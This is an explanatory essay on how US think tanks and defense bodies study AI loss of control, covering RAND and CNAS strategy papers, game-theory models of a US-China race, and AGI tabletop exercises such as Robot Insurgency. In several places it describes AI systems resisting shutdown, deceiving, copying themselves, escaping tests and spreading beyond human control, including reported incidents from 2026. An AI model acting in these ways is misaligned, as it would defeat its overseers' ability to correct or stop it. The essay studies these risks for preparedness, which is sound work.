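On May 27, 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) left it with 30 civilian positions, with at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery.

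Press accounts disagree about how large the office had been. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a staff of 94, with 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* puts the number of civilians at 118. The office lost about 63 percent of its civilian positions by the first count and 75 percent by the second.

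The order also ended the office's contractor support, which included IDA's work. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year from an office that cost about $377 million. IDA's president at the time, Norton Schwartz, wrote to staff in June that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. He said the loss affected the whole organization and that IDA could not keep all its employees. IDA had considered such an outcome unlikely. It had not dismissed anyone when CBS News reported the letter, but it confirmed that it would cut staff.

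The office was one client within the Defense Department, which sponsors IDA's main center, but losing it threatened jobs throughout IDA. Limits on an FFRDC's outside work made the lost income hard to replace. The close relationship gave IDA's analysts access to test data and a say in how the Pentagon judged weapons, but it also made them vulnerable when the Pentagon wanted less of that work.

MITRE lost work too. The testing office had spent much of its money on contracts with IDA and MITRE, and the cuts affected 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. But MITRE has several federal sponsors and a much larger budget, and a group of companies supports its work on ATLAS, so no single Pentagon office could stop that work by canceling a contract.

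Former officials defended the office and its contractors. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's former head of acquisition, called it "the hammer" that made the armed services test new systems thoroughly, because they knew it would report any shortcomings to Congress. The office was then overseeing more than 230 weapons systems, and Robert Behler, who had led it during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could meet its legal duties. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to reversing a policy set by Congress.

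Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Weapon Systems Testing*, a 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered how the changes affected IDA's analysis and management of test data. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO warned that the testing office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if these problems continued.

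DOT&E still published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* in March 2026. IDA's division for operational testing also survived. Its new director, Breeana Anderson, had helped introduce the department's testing manuals and led analyses that Congress required, according to IDA's *Breeana Anderson Named Director, Operational Evaluation Division* (2026). It is unclear how much of IDA's AI work the cuts interrupted, because CBS News could not establish which programs had stopped.

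## Strategy papers that present loss of control as a security problem

MITRE's catalogue covers only demonstrated dangers, and IDA's methods require a system to test. Researchers writing a strategy paper can instead assume that a far more capable AI is coming and ask what a government should do about it. This approach is suited to studying loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Since early 2025, RAND and CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, have published several such papers for national security planners.

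### RAND's five problems

In March 2025 Jim Mitre told a Senate armed services subcommittee that AGI would pose five problems for the United States. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), condensed a paper of the same name that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published in February. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

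| Problem | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its rival unable to retaliate in kind |
| Systemic shifts | Armed forces adopt AGI widely, which changes how they fight and favors the countries that adapt best |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI teaches people without training how to make dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | AGI acts in the world on its own, beyond human control |
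| Instability | Countries racing for AGI misjudge one another and come to blows |

Loss of control is the extreme case of the fourth problem. Mitre described an AGI that is good at programming, "breaks out of the box" and acts across the internet. It might be misaligned, and pursuing its objectives might then give it a reason to resist shutdown.

RAND's "Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" includes misalignment by describing AGI as a possible "independent actor on the global stage", which puts it in the same category as states and terrorist groups. The other four problems concern people who misuse AI or compete for it, which are familiar concerns for the Pentagon.

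That June, Mitre told a national security audience that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that hurried to get a wonder weapon first might cut its safety tests short and frighten its rival. Strict limits on who may use AGI would keep it away from would-be terrorists but also slow the wide adoption that decides who gains from a systemic shift.

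Mitre offered the list as a rubric for judging the next National Defense Strategy. An official who worked through it would have to consider loss of control, at least briefly. But Mitre did not rank the problems or propose remedies for them in the testimony.

### Preparing for an emergency

RAND published a much more practical paper in July 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This can happen even if the model has no hostile aims. The paper points to early warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves.

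Suppose a developer's staff notice a model sending files to a computer it should not be able to reach. They must first decide whether this is a software fault, a theft or the start of a loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which signs matter most. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Detection is even harder for openly released models, because people can modify and run them with little oversight.

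The staff then have to know whom to call. Companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and there was no clear threshold at which an incident became an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection are necessary for containment but may not be enough, and they may come too late if the model already controls significant resources.

The paper recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that governments track large computing resources. It said developers should write escalation procedures and rehearse them, much as players do in the RAND crisis exercises that Smith and colleagues described. Governments should also consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. For containment, the paper recommended fast and flexible measures, more alignment research, better protection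 of model weights, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already taken this approach, drawing on counterterrorism and pandemic planning to examine how well the federal government could respond to AI emergencies, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. RAND's paper did not settle the definition. By November 2025, loss of control appeared in a California law, a Senate bill and a European code of practice, but policymakers still had no shared understanding of it that they could act on, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

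In February 2026 another nonprofit, the Institute for Security and Technology, published a severity scale for loss-of-control incidents. *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapted "indications and warning", the intelligence agencies' practice of watching for small signs, such as troop movements, that an attack is coming. At level 5 of the scale, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and the harm is large and hard to contain. If governments adopted a scale like this, it could give them the threshold that RAND found missing.

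### Agents that never stop

In the autumn of 2026, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. The title refers to agents that operate outside human control and "pursue open-ended, evolving survival" (quoted in Hermes, 2026, *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post written by an AI). Hayum, Egan and Withers argued that such agents will be possible soon, if they are not already.

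Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) attributes the danger to agents that never stop rather than agents that go rogue on a task. An agent that breaks rules to finish a job stops when it finishes or its operator cancels the job, but an agent trying to persist has no natural end point. A kill switch also requires someone to control the machine, and an agent with copies on rented computers in several countries would have no single machine to switch off.

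Earlier in the year, CNAS had given the government more conventional advice in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), addressed to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The paper described trust as the main difficulty with agents. Many of the security questions were old ones, such as securing inputs, monitoring actions and controlling access, though agents also brought new problems. Such measures could keep an agent from escaping but would do much less about one already running on unmonitored computers.

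*On the Loose*, an essay that predates the CNAS report, drew very different policy conclusions from a similar forecast. It called self-sustaining AI inevitable and argued that no regulation, including a ban on open models, would prevent it. On this view, people might even want more open models so that they could defend themselves.

### How an argument about shutdown changed

The fear of an AI that resists shutdown goes back at least to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot, unless designed very carefully, would "resist being turned off", try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources, all without being programmed to. The robot can't win games while it is off, and almost any other goal would also give it a reason to stay on.

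Mitre's testimony used the same phrase about being turned off and cited Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who worries about these risks. It kept the link between having objectives and resisting shutdown, but dropped the point that harmless goals can produce the same behavior, and with it the emphasis on careful design. It also added the reference to a "global stage." Bengio brought the idea to security specialists without going through RAND as well, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, which he wrote for the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum.

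The paper by Somani and colleagues turned "self-preservation" into an item on a list of warning signs. Why a system would preserve itself mattered less, because an emergency team needs to know what to look for. The CNAS definition of sovereign agents went further and made survival the agent's goal. Omohundro had treated survival as a means to some other goal, so a designer who got that goal right might prevent the problem. It is too late to do that with a sovereign agent, so the remaining response is to find it and cut off its resources.

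CNAS (2026) kept more of the AI safety argument in its March 2026 paper on alignment for national security agencies. It wrote that misalignment can arise in training with no adversary involved, and may get worse as systems become more capable. AI safety researchers say nearly the same thing, and CNAS evidently thought a defense audience would accept the argument without having it weakened.

### Philip Root's games

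Mitre's fifth problem, instability, can be studied with the game theory that Schelling and others used at RAND. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The payoffs below are illustrative, not Root's. The first number in each pair is for the United States.

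| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two countries get the most combined growth if both cooperate. But if China cooperates, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from cooperating, and if China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each.

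Root then added wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and found that each made the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition usually helps by letting each side punish the other's cheating later. In the illustrative game, if both countries respond to sabotage by never cooperating again, cooperation can last as long as each round has at least a 25 percent chance of being followed by another. If a wonder weapon raised the reward for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 5 to 20, the required chance would rise to about 84 percent. A weapon that decided the contest might also leave no later round in which to punish sabotage.

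Root's last version includes misalignment as one of several risks that build up over time and could make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that each country's sabotage adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a shared disaster, perhaps because both then work in more haste, and that the disaster would lower each country's payoff by 20. Each act of sabotage then lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 2. Cooperation is now better whatever the rival does, because it yields 4 rather than 3 with a cooperative rival and −2 rather than −3 with a hostile one.

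If the disaster would mean a loss of only 5, sabotage is again the better choice. The result therefore depends on what leaders on both sides believe. If American leaders expect a loss of 20 and Chinese leaders a loss of 5, the United States cooperates and China sabotages. In this model, an American paper on loss of control could leave the United States worse off unless Chinese officials also found it persuasive.

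Critics doubt that the prisoner's dilemma is the right place to start. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputed the assumption that each side prefers to build advanced AI whatever the other does. The illustrative game also stops being a prisoner's dilemma if the disaster is severe enough. A model that begins with the dilemma and adds misalignment at the end could lead readers to see rivalry as the basic condition and misalignment as a complication.

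### Riding out the race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggested a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any country's bid to dominate through AI. RAND's Michael Mazarr did not consider threats to attack a rival's AI projects credible and, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, preferred mutual restraint, assurances and resilience.

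*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies most on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller worry that countries will race all-out because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. They propose making the American AI industry and its supporting systems harder to disrupt, and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The plan does not try to win the race or slow anyone down. A country that can ride out a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic, as did a country whose bombers could survive a first strike.

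This advice is sensible for dealing with a rival's AI but less helpful for dealing with a misaligned American model. Networks that recover quickly from an attack would limit the damage such a model could do, but data centers built to keep running under attack might also be harder to shut down if the model were running in them.

### Papers that put American advantage first

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) assumed that AGI was imminent or already here and examined how the United States or China might gain or lose power from it. It covered five mechanisms: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, political effects at home, and "large-scale misalignment or loss of control." Mitre had treated loss of control, the fourth item on its list, as a problem for everyone, while *Superpowers and AGI* also treated it as something that could put one country ahead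 of the other.

In the paper, CNAS was skeptical of the usual account of a race to AGI. It doubted that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to use it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. It also found that AGI was not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley. Two of the paper's nine recommendations, talks with China and better tracking of AI capabilities, could help with loss of control, but none directly concerned making AGI do what its developers intend.

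CNAS also recommended preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China built it first. Whoever stole a model could acquire any misalignment along with its capabilities, and would know less than the developer about how it was trained. An analyst whose main concern was misalignment would probably have raised this risk first.

Safety and national advantage can support each other. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argued that complex systems make some AI accidents inevitable, and that a country which handles them well may overtake one that got to advanced AI first. For example, a country that gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents would keep 60. A second country that starts three years later, gains 90 and loses 15 would keep 75, and its total would catch up 12 years after it starts. Jackson regretted that AI safety writing so rarely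 made this case.

The argument could persuade officials who care little about safety for its own sake, but it works only for accidents a country can survive, because no country can catch up after a permanent loss of control. Another RAND paper, *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), handles this better by treating catastrophic and irreversible risk as a limit on which strategies are permissible. Governments could then weigh national advantage only among the permissible strategies.

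### The incidents of 2026

CNAS still treated AGI as hypothetical in August 2026, but that summer AI agents had broken out of their tests and reached real systems. Companies responded by tightening security. Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection had not kept up. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

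These events support Somani and colleagues more than the papers about great powers. The trouble began during tests inside companies, with no attack by a rival and no agreement that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's response also resembled what Somani and colleagues advised. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and uses safety cases.

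The pause is weaker evidence for *Sovereign Agents*. OpenAI was still able to stop its model, and gaining internet access falls far short of surviving on the internet. An 11-day halt also reveals little about whether a company would give up a lead over its competitors, as a country would have to do to cooperate in Root's games.

### Speculation and crisis management

Skeptics can object that a respected name makes guesses look like findings. CNAS called its method "informed speculation". RAND labeled Root's paper and the rideout proposal as perspectives, and Mitre's testimony included a statement that it was not a research publication. Somani and colleagues, by contrast, wrote a peer-reviewed research report. An official who sees RAND's name on all four may not notice that they are different kinds of publication. Game-theory models add to the problem because a reviewer can check the algebra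 but not the chance of a disaster.

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, replied that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and armed forces whether or not anyone crosses a threshold called AGI. This is a good reason to plan for powerful AI, but the warning signs and the escapes of 2026 better justify the particular fear of a model that resists shutdown.

People in AI safety object that emergency planning treats a misaligned model like a hurricane, as something that arrives and needs a response, when the real task is to build models that nobody has to contain. That is a fair criticism of *Superpowers and AGI*, but not of Somani and colleagues, who asked for alignment research, or of *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, for which Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 experts for RAND about ways to make catastrophes less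 likely.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, made the opposite complaint, that existing work focuses almost entirely on alignment and prevention. Gruetzemacher distinguished incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. When it would be impossible, the only useful response is to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI could attack.

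Defense officials are better placed to do that, or to rehearse a shutdown, than to solve alignment. But their plans depend on someone noticing the emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. A model that hid its aims could appear normal until it controlled enough resources to make containment fail.

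## Tabletop exercises about AGI crises

Most officials who had to manage an AI emergency would be doing it for the first time. RAND tries to give them practice through tabletop exercises, discussion-based games in which participants play officials responding to a fictional crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that colleagues had run 52 games about AGI over the previous year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The number of games has since reached the "hundreds", according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

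### The "Day After" format

RAND used its "Day After" exercise format long before it studied AGI. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces the name to a 1983 television film about nuclear war. RAND analysts applied the format to the spread of nuclear weapons and then, in 1995, to cyberattacks, which were new to most senior officials. In *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996), Molander, Riddile and Wilson described six runs of an exercise in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and computer systems in the United States are as vulnerable to attack as those near the fighting. They thought the format was a good way to teach policymakers a technical subject quickly.

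RAND keeps the AGI version simple so that it can repeat a game with many different groups. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours and do not have to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned position but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it.

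Each game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and they can ask questions. The players work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them to judge their first response. Some groups also consider what the government could have done beforehand.

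RAND sets the games only 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics, foreign relations and weaknesses in infrastructure are much as they are today. Officials can therefore draw on what they know about their own agencies.

A note-taker records the discussion. Afterward, analysts who watched the games compare the notes from every run of a scenario, looking for the questions that decisions depended on and the capabilities and prewritten plans ("playbooks") that players wished they had. The analysts also include needs that players only implied, so the results partly reflect their own interpretation.

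### Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is about loss of control, the emergency Somani and colleagues had urged governments to prepare for. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and made small changes between games to sharpen the discussion.

The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected.

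| Suspected culprit | Response that players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Uncontrolled AI | Cooperate rapidly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

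Players concluded that they could not confront China and cooperate with it at the same time. If the United States mobilized forces around Taiwan, Chinese officials would be unlikely to work closely with it on securing computer networks. Waiting for better evidence would also be risky, because it would give an uncontrolled AI time to spread and a hostile government time to prepare another attack.

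They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that an attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

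Every group wanted to strike back at the AI, but the players were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four groups also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could. Private companies make and run most of these machines, many robots come from abroad, and a software-controlled switch might not work on a machine the AI had already taken over.

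The players in the 1995 cyber exercises had broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not be an effective defense. The difference may come more from the scenarios than from any change in official thinking, since in Robot Insurgency the machines themselves are killing people.

Some of the most useful points came up in only one or two groups. One group realized that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems they needed to organize a response. Two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others expected vigilantes to wreck equipment needed for the recovery. All four groups wanted the government to set up a back channel with China before such an emergency.

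Much of this advice came from people who had never worked in government.

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
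| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth game. Any agreement among all four groups therefore includes the third, in which one official and nine junior analysts imagined what a cabinet would do. The officials had relevant experience. They included former deputy secretaries, and RAND invited people from the departments responsible for defense, diplomacy, finance and commerce and from the intelligence agencies.

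### RAND's games about a race, a virus and the economy

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario presents China mainly as a rival. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

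Players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. They discussed helping American companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. Their recommendations depended partly on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did were more willing to act aggressively and bypass normal government procedures, even at some risk to stability between the United States and China.

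Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had heard the same briefing, so the game may have revealed what players already believed more than it changed their minds.

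The choice of scenario could still affect what officials take away. In two hours of Robot Insurgency, players learn why the United States might need China's help, but officials who played only Two Moonshots would spend that time worrying about a Chinese lead. The premise of Two Moonshots is also open to question, because CNAS doubts that China's AI community is aiming mainly for AGI.

RAND's Viral Uplift scenario concerns misuse of AI to make biological weapons. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026).

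Players argued about whether AI adds to existing biological dangers or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on stopping the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This wouldn't make AI models safer, but it would help in any pandemic, whether or not AI was involved, so officials could support it without settling the argument about AI.

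RAND has also held games about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) compiles observations from 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and that existing safety nets might be inadequate. RAND concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

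This is the largest of the published sets and the furthest from traditional defense work. It included people who wouldn't normally sit on a committee of security officials but would have to deal with mass unemployment. A game about jobs also doesn't need a foreign enemy, so players are less likely to treat AI mainly as a contest with China.

### Exercises for governments in Europe and Canada

Most players in most of the Robot Insurgency games were analysts, and only 17 current and former officials took part. RAND later reached more officials through exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior government policymakers, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 officials, for a total of at least 45.

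RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, putting AI safety researchers' work into a form that a group of officials could discuss in an afternoon.

The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. In the scenario, criminals begin using it for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the government considers a national asset. The ministers also have no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.

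In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same capabilities and few safeguards, and anyone can download its weights. The government could pressure the developer of FlowGPT, but that would not stop people from using the new model, and neither would RAND's security levels for model weights.

The officials spent valuable time debating whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine problem, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. Somani and colleagues had already identified the lack of a clear threshold as a problem. The experience of these serving officials supports that finding, though RAND was involved in both pieces of work, so they are not fully independent.

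Officials also wanted their own experts to evaluate models, and they wanted a review of how exposed critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They preferred giving practical instructions to the organizations most at risk over issuing a general warning or saying nothing. Governments could use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. Officials also debated whether to share intelligence with only a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with possible adversaries.

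In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* described the findings as preliminary but urged governments to begin assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

An American exercise in June 2024 stayed closer to existing threats. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the federal government works with companies on cybersecurity, brought together more than 50 AI experts for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Officials from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir attended. Participants worked on how to share information about those threats.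 An exercise like this is more likely than one with analysts playing cabinet members to reveal practical problems, such as a company not knowing whom to call.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented series of exercises from outside RAND is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere developed. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Each game took about four and a half hours on average.

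Players in the original tabletop version form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can also keep their actions secret from one another. Research moves a team along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. Each team also has a budget and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. A facilitator decides the results of the teams' choices, and the next turn starts from there.

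This makes Intelligence Rising quite different from RAND's games. RAND writes both turns in advance, so in Robot Insurgency the AI agents have spread by the second turn whatever the players did in the first. In Intelligence Rising, a company that neglects security may find out several turns later that a rival has copied its model. Players see the consequences of their choices, but how realistic those consequences are depends on the facilitator's judgment.

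Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the exercises. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the paper, companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Even when players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another and often resorted to deception.

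Games tended to end better when governments coordinated or developers paused before reaching the most advanced AI. But facilitators decided how safe an advanced AI turned out to be, so good endings after a pause partly reflect the facilitators' own views of what a pause would achieve. In almost every game, at least one team promoted AI safety, though sometimes perhaps only to gain influence.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues were frank about this problem. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper with one other researcher. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also observed that governments usually failed to keep up with companies, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The result therefore shows how players coped with that assumption, but doesn't show that it is right.

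The players were not typical of governments either. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and most of the others were for groups such as AI companies, think tanks and university courses. In 39 of the 43 games, at least some players had expert knowledge of AI or were training to work in the field. This expertise probably made the moves more technically realistic, but it makes the games a weaker guide to what a cabinet would do.

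### What wargames can establish

Bartels, a wargaming scholar whose work Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarized, divides policy games by purpose: exploring how experts understand a problem, looking for new options, varying the conditions to see how decisions change, and judging players' decisions against a standard. RAND's AGI games serve the first two purposes. They do not test whether any option would work, because the crisis follows the same path whichever one the players choose.

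Players can only respond to the crisis that the designers give them. In Robot Insurgency, players stressed the need to find out quickly who had carried out the attack, but RAND had withheld that information. Similarly, players in the 1995 exercises liked the idea of protecting a minimum set of essential computer systems, which Molander and colleagues then recommended studying, but the exercise itself had introduced that idea. Suggestions that the designers did not introduce, such as the point about compromised communications, are more informative.

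Lawson has a more basic objection, which is that "day after" exercises present catastrophe as inevitable and use fear to promote policies that benefit whoever tells the story. Lawson adds that journalists then treat the existence of the exercise as evidence of the threat. Lawson was writing mainly about AI companies. By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and others were reportedly running their own scenarios of runaway AI, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* in Tom's Hardware.

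Lawson pointed out that RAND's cyber scenarios in the 1990s imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks, but in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. The example is a useful warning against treating a vivid scenario as likely. A game can still be worthwhile if its exact crisis never happens, provided the preparations help in other crises. Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness", and Lawson agreed that planning is important and that political scientists have made wargaming more systematic.

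Some of the RAND donors who helped pay for Robot Insurgency worry about AI and have an interest in officials taking it seriously. Robot Insurgency emphasizes loss of control because the harm could be very large, even though nobody knows how it would happen. Loss of control is a reasonable subject for a game, but the players' alarm at the second turn is not evidence of how likely such an event is.

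The small number of games also limits what anyone can conclude. Players in a group influence one another, so Robot Insurgency provides closer to four observations than 50. Suppose that every group in a series reached the same conclusion, and that the groups were a random sample of all those that might have played. One could then say with 95 percent confidence only that the true share of groups that would reach it was above the figure in the last column.

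| Series | Games | Minimum true share |
|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT in Europe | 3 | 37% |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 47% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 61% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 74% |
| Economic and civil society games | 26 | 89% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 93% |

So even if four out of four groups agree, fewer than half of all possible groups might. The uncertainty is greater still because none of these series used a random sample. For Robot Insurgency, RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by invitees or RAND experts. Officials who think the subject is silly are less likely to have taken part.

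The numbers matter when RAND or its readers treat what players raised as evidence of what governments would or should do. They matter much less if the aim is to find problems that nobody had thought of, because one player who notices that the telephones may not work has helped, even if 49 others missed it.

Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. This could show whether better information makes groups less likely to confront the wrong country, but they would need many more games. If four groups had the new capability and four did not, the result would be convincing only if all four groups in one set confronted the wrong country and none in the other did. A difference that large would occur about 3 percent of the time if the capability had no effect, while a result of four groups against one could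 easily be luck.

### Whether the games change minds

Supporters of tabletop exercises often argue that going through even a fictional crisis affects people more than reading about one. Some informal evidence supports this. Molander and colleagues observed that players almost always seemed to see the cyber threat as a bigger problem by the end of an exercise, as the RAND team had after working on it for longer. But they found no strong statistical consensus about how serious the threat was or where it was heading.

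Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large changes in some players' beliefs about AI. Playing through the steps from the present to a very different future seemed to make players more willing to discuss possibilities that might sound too speculative at work. Many also became more modest about their plans after watching other teams ruin those plans. These were the facilitators' impressions during and just after the games. A separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way when the paper came out.

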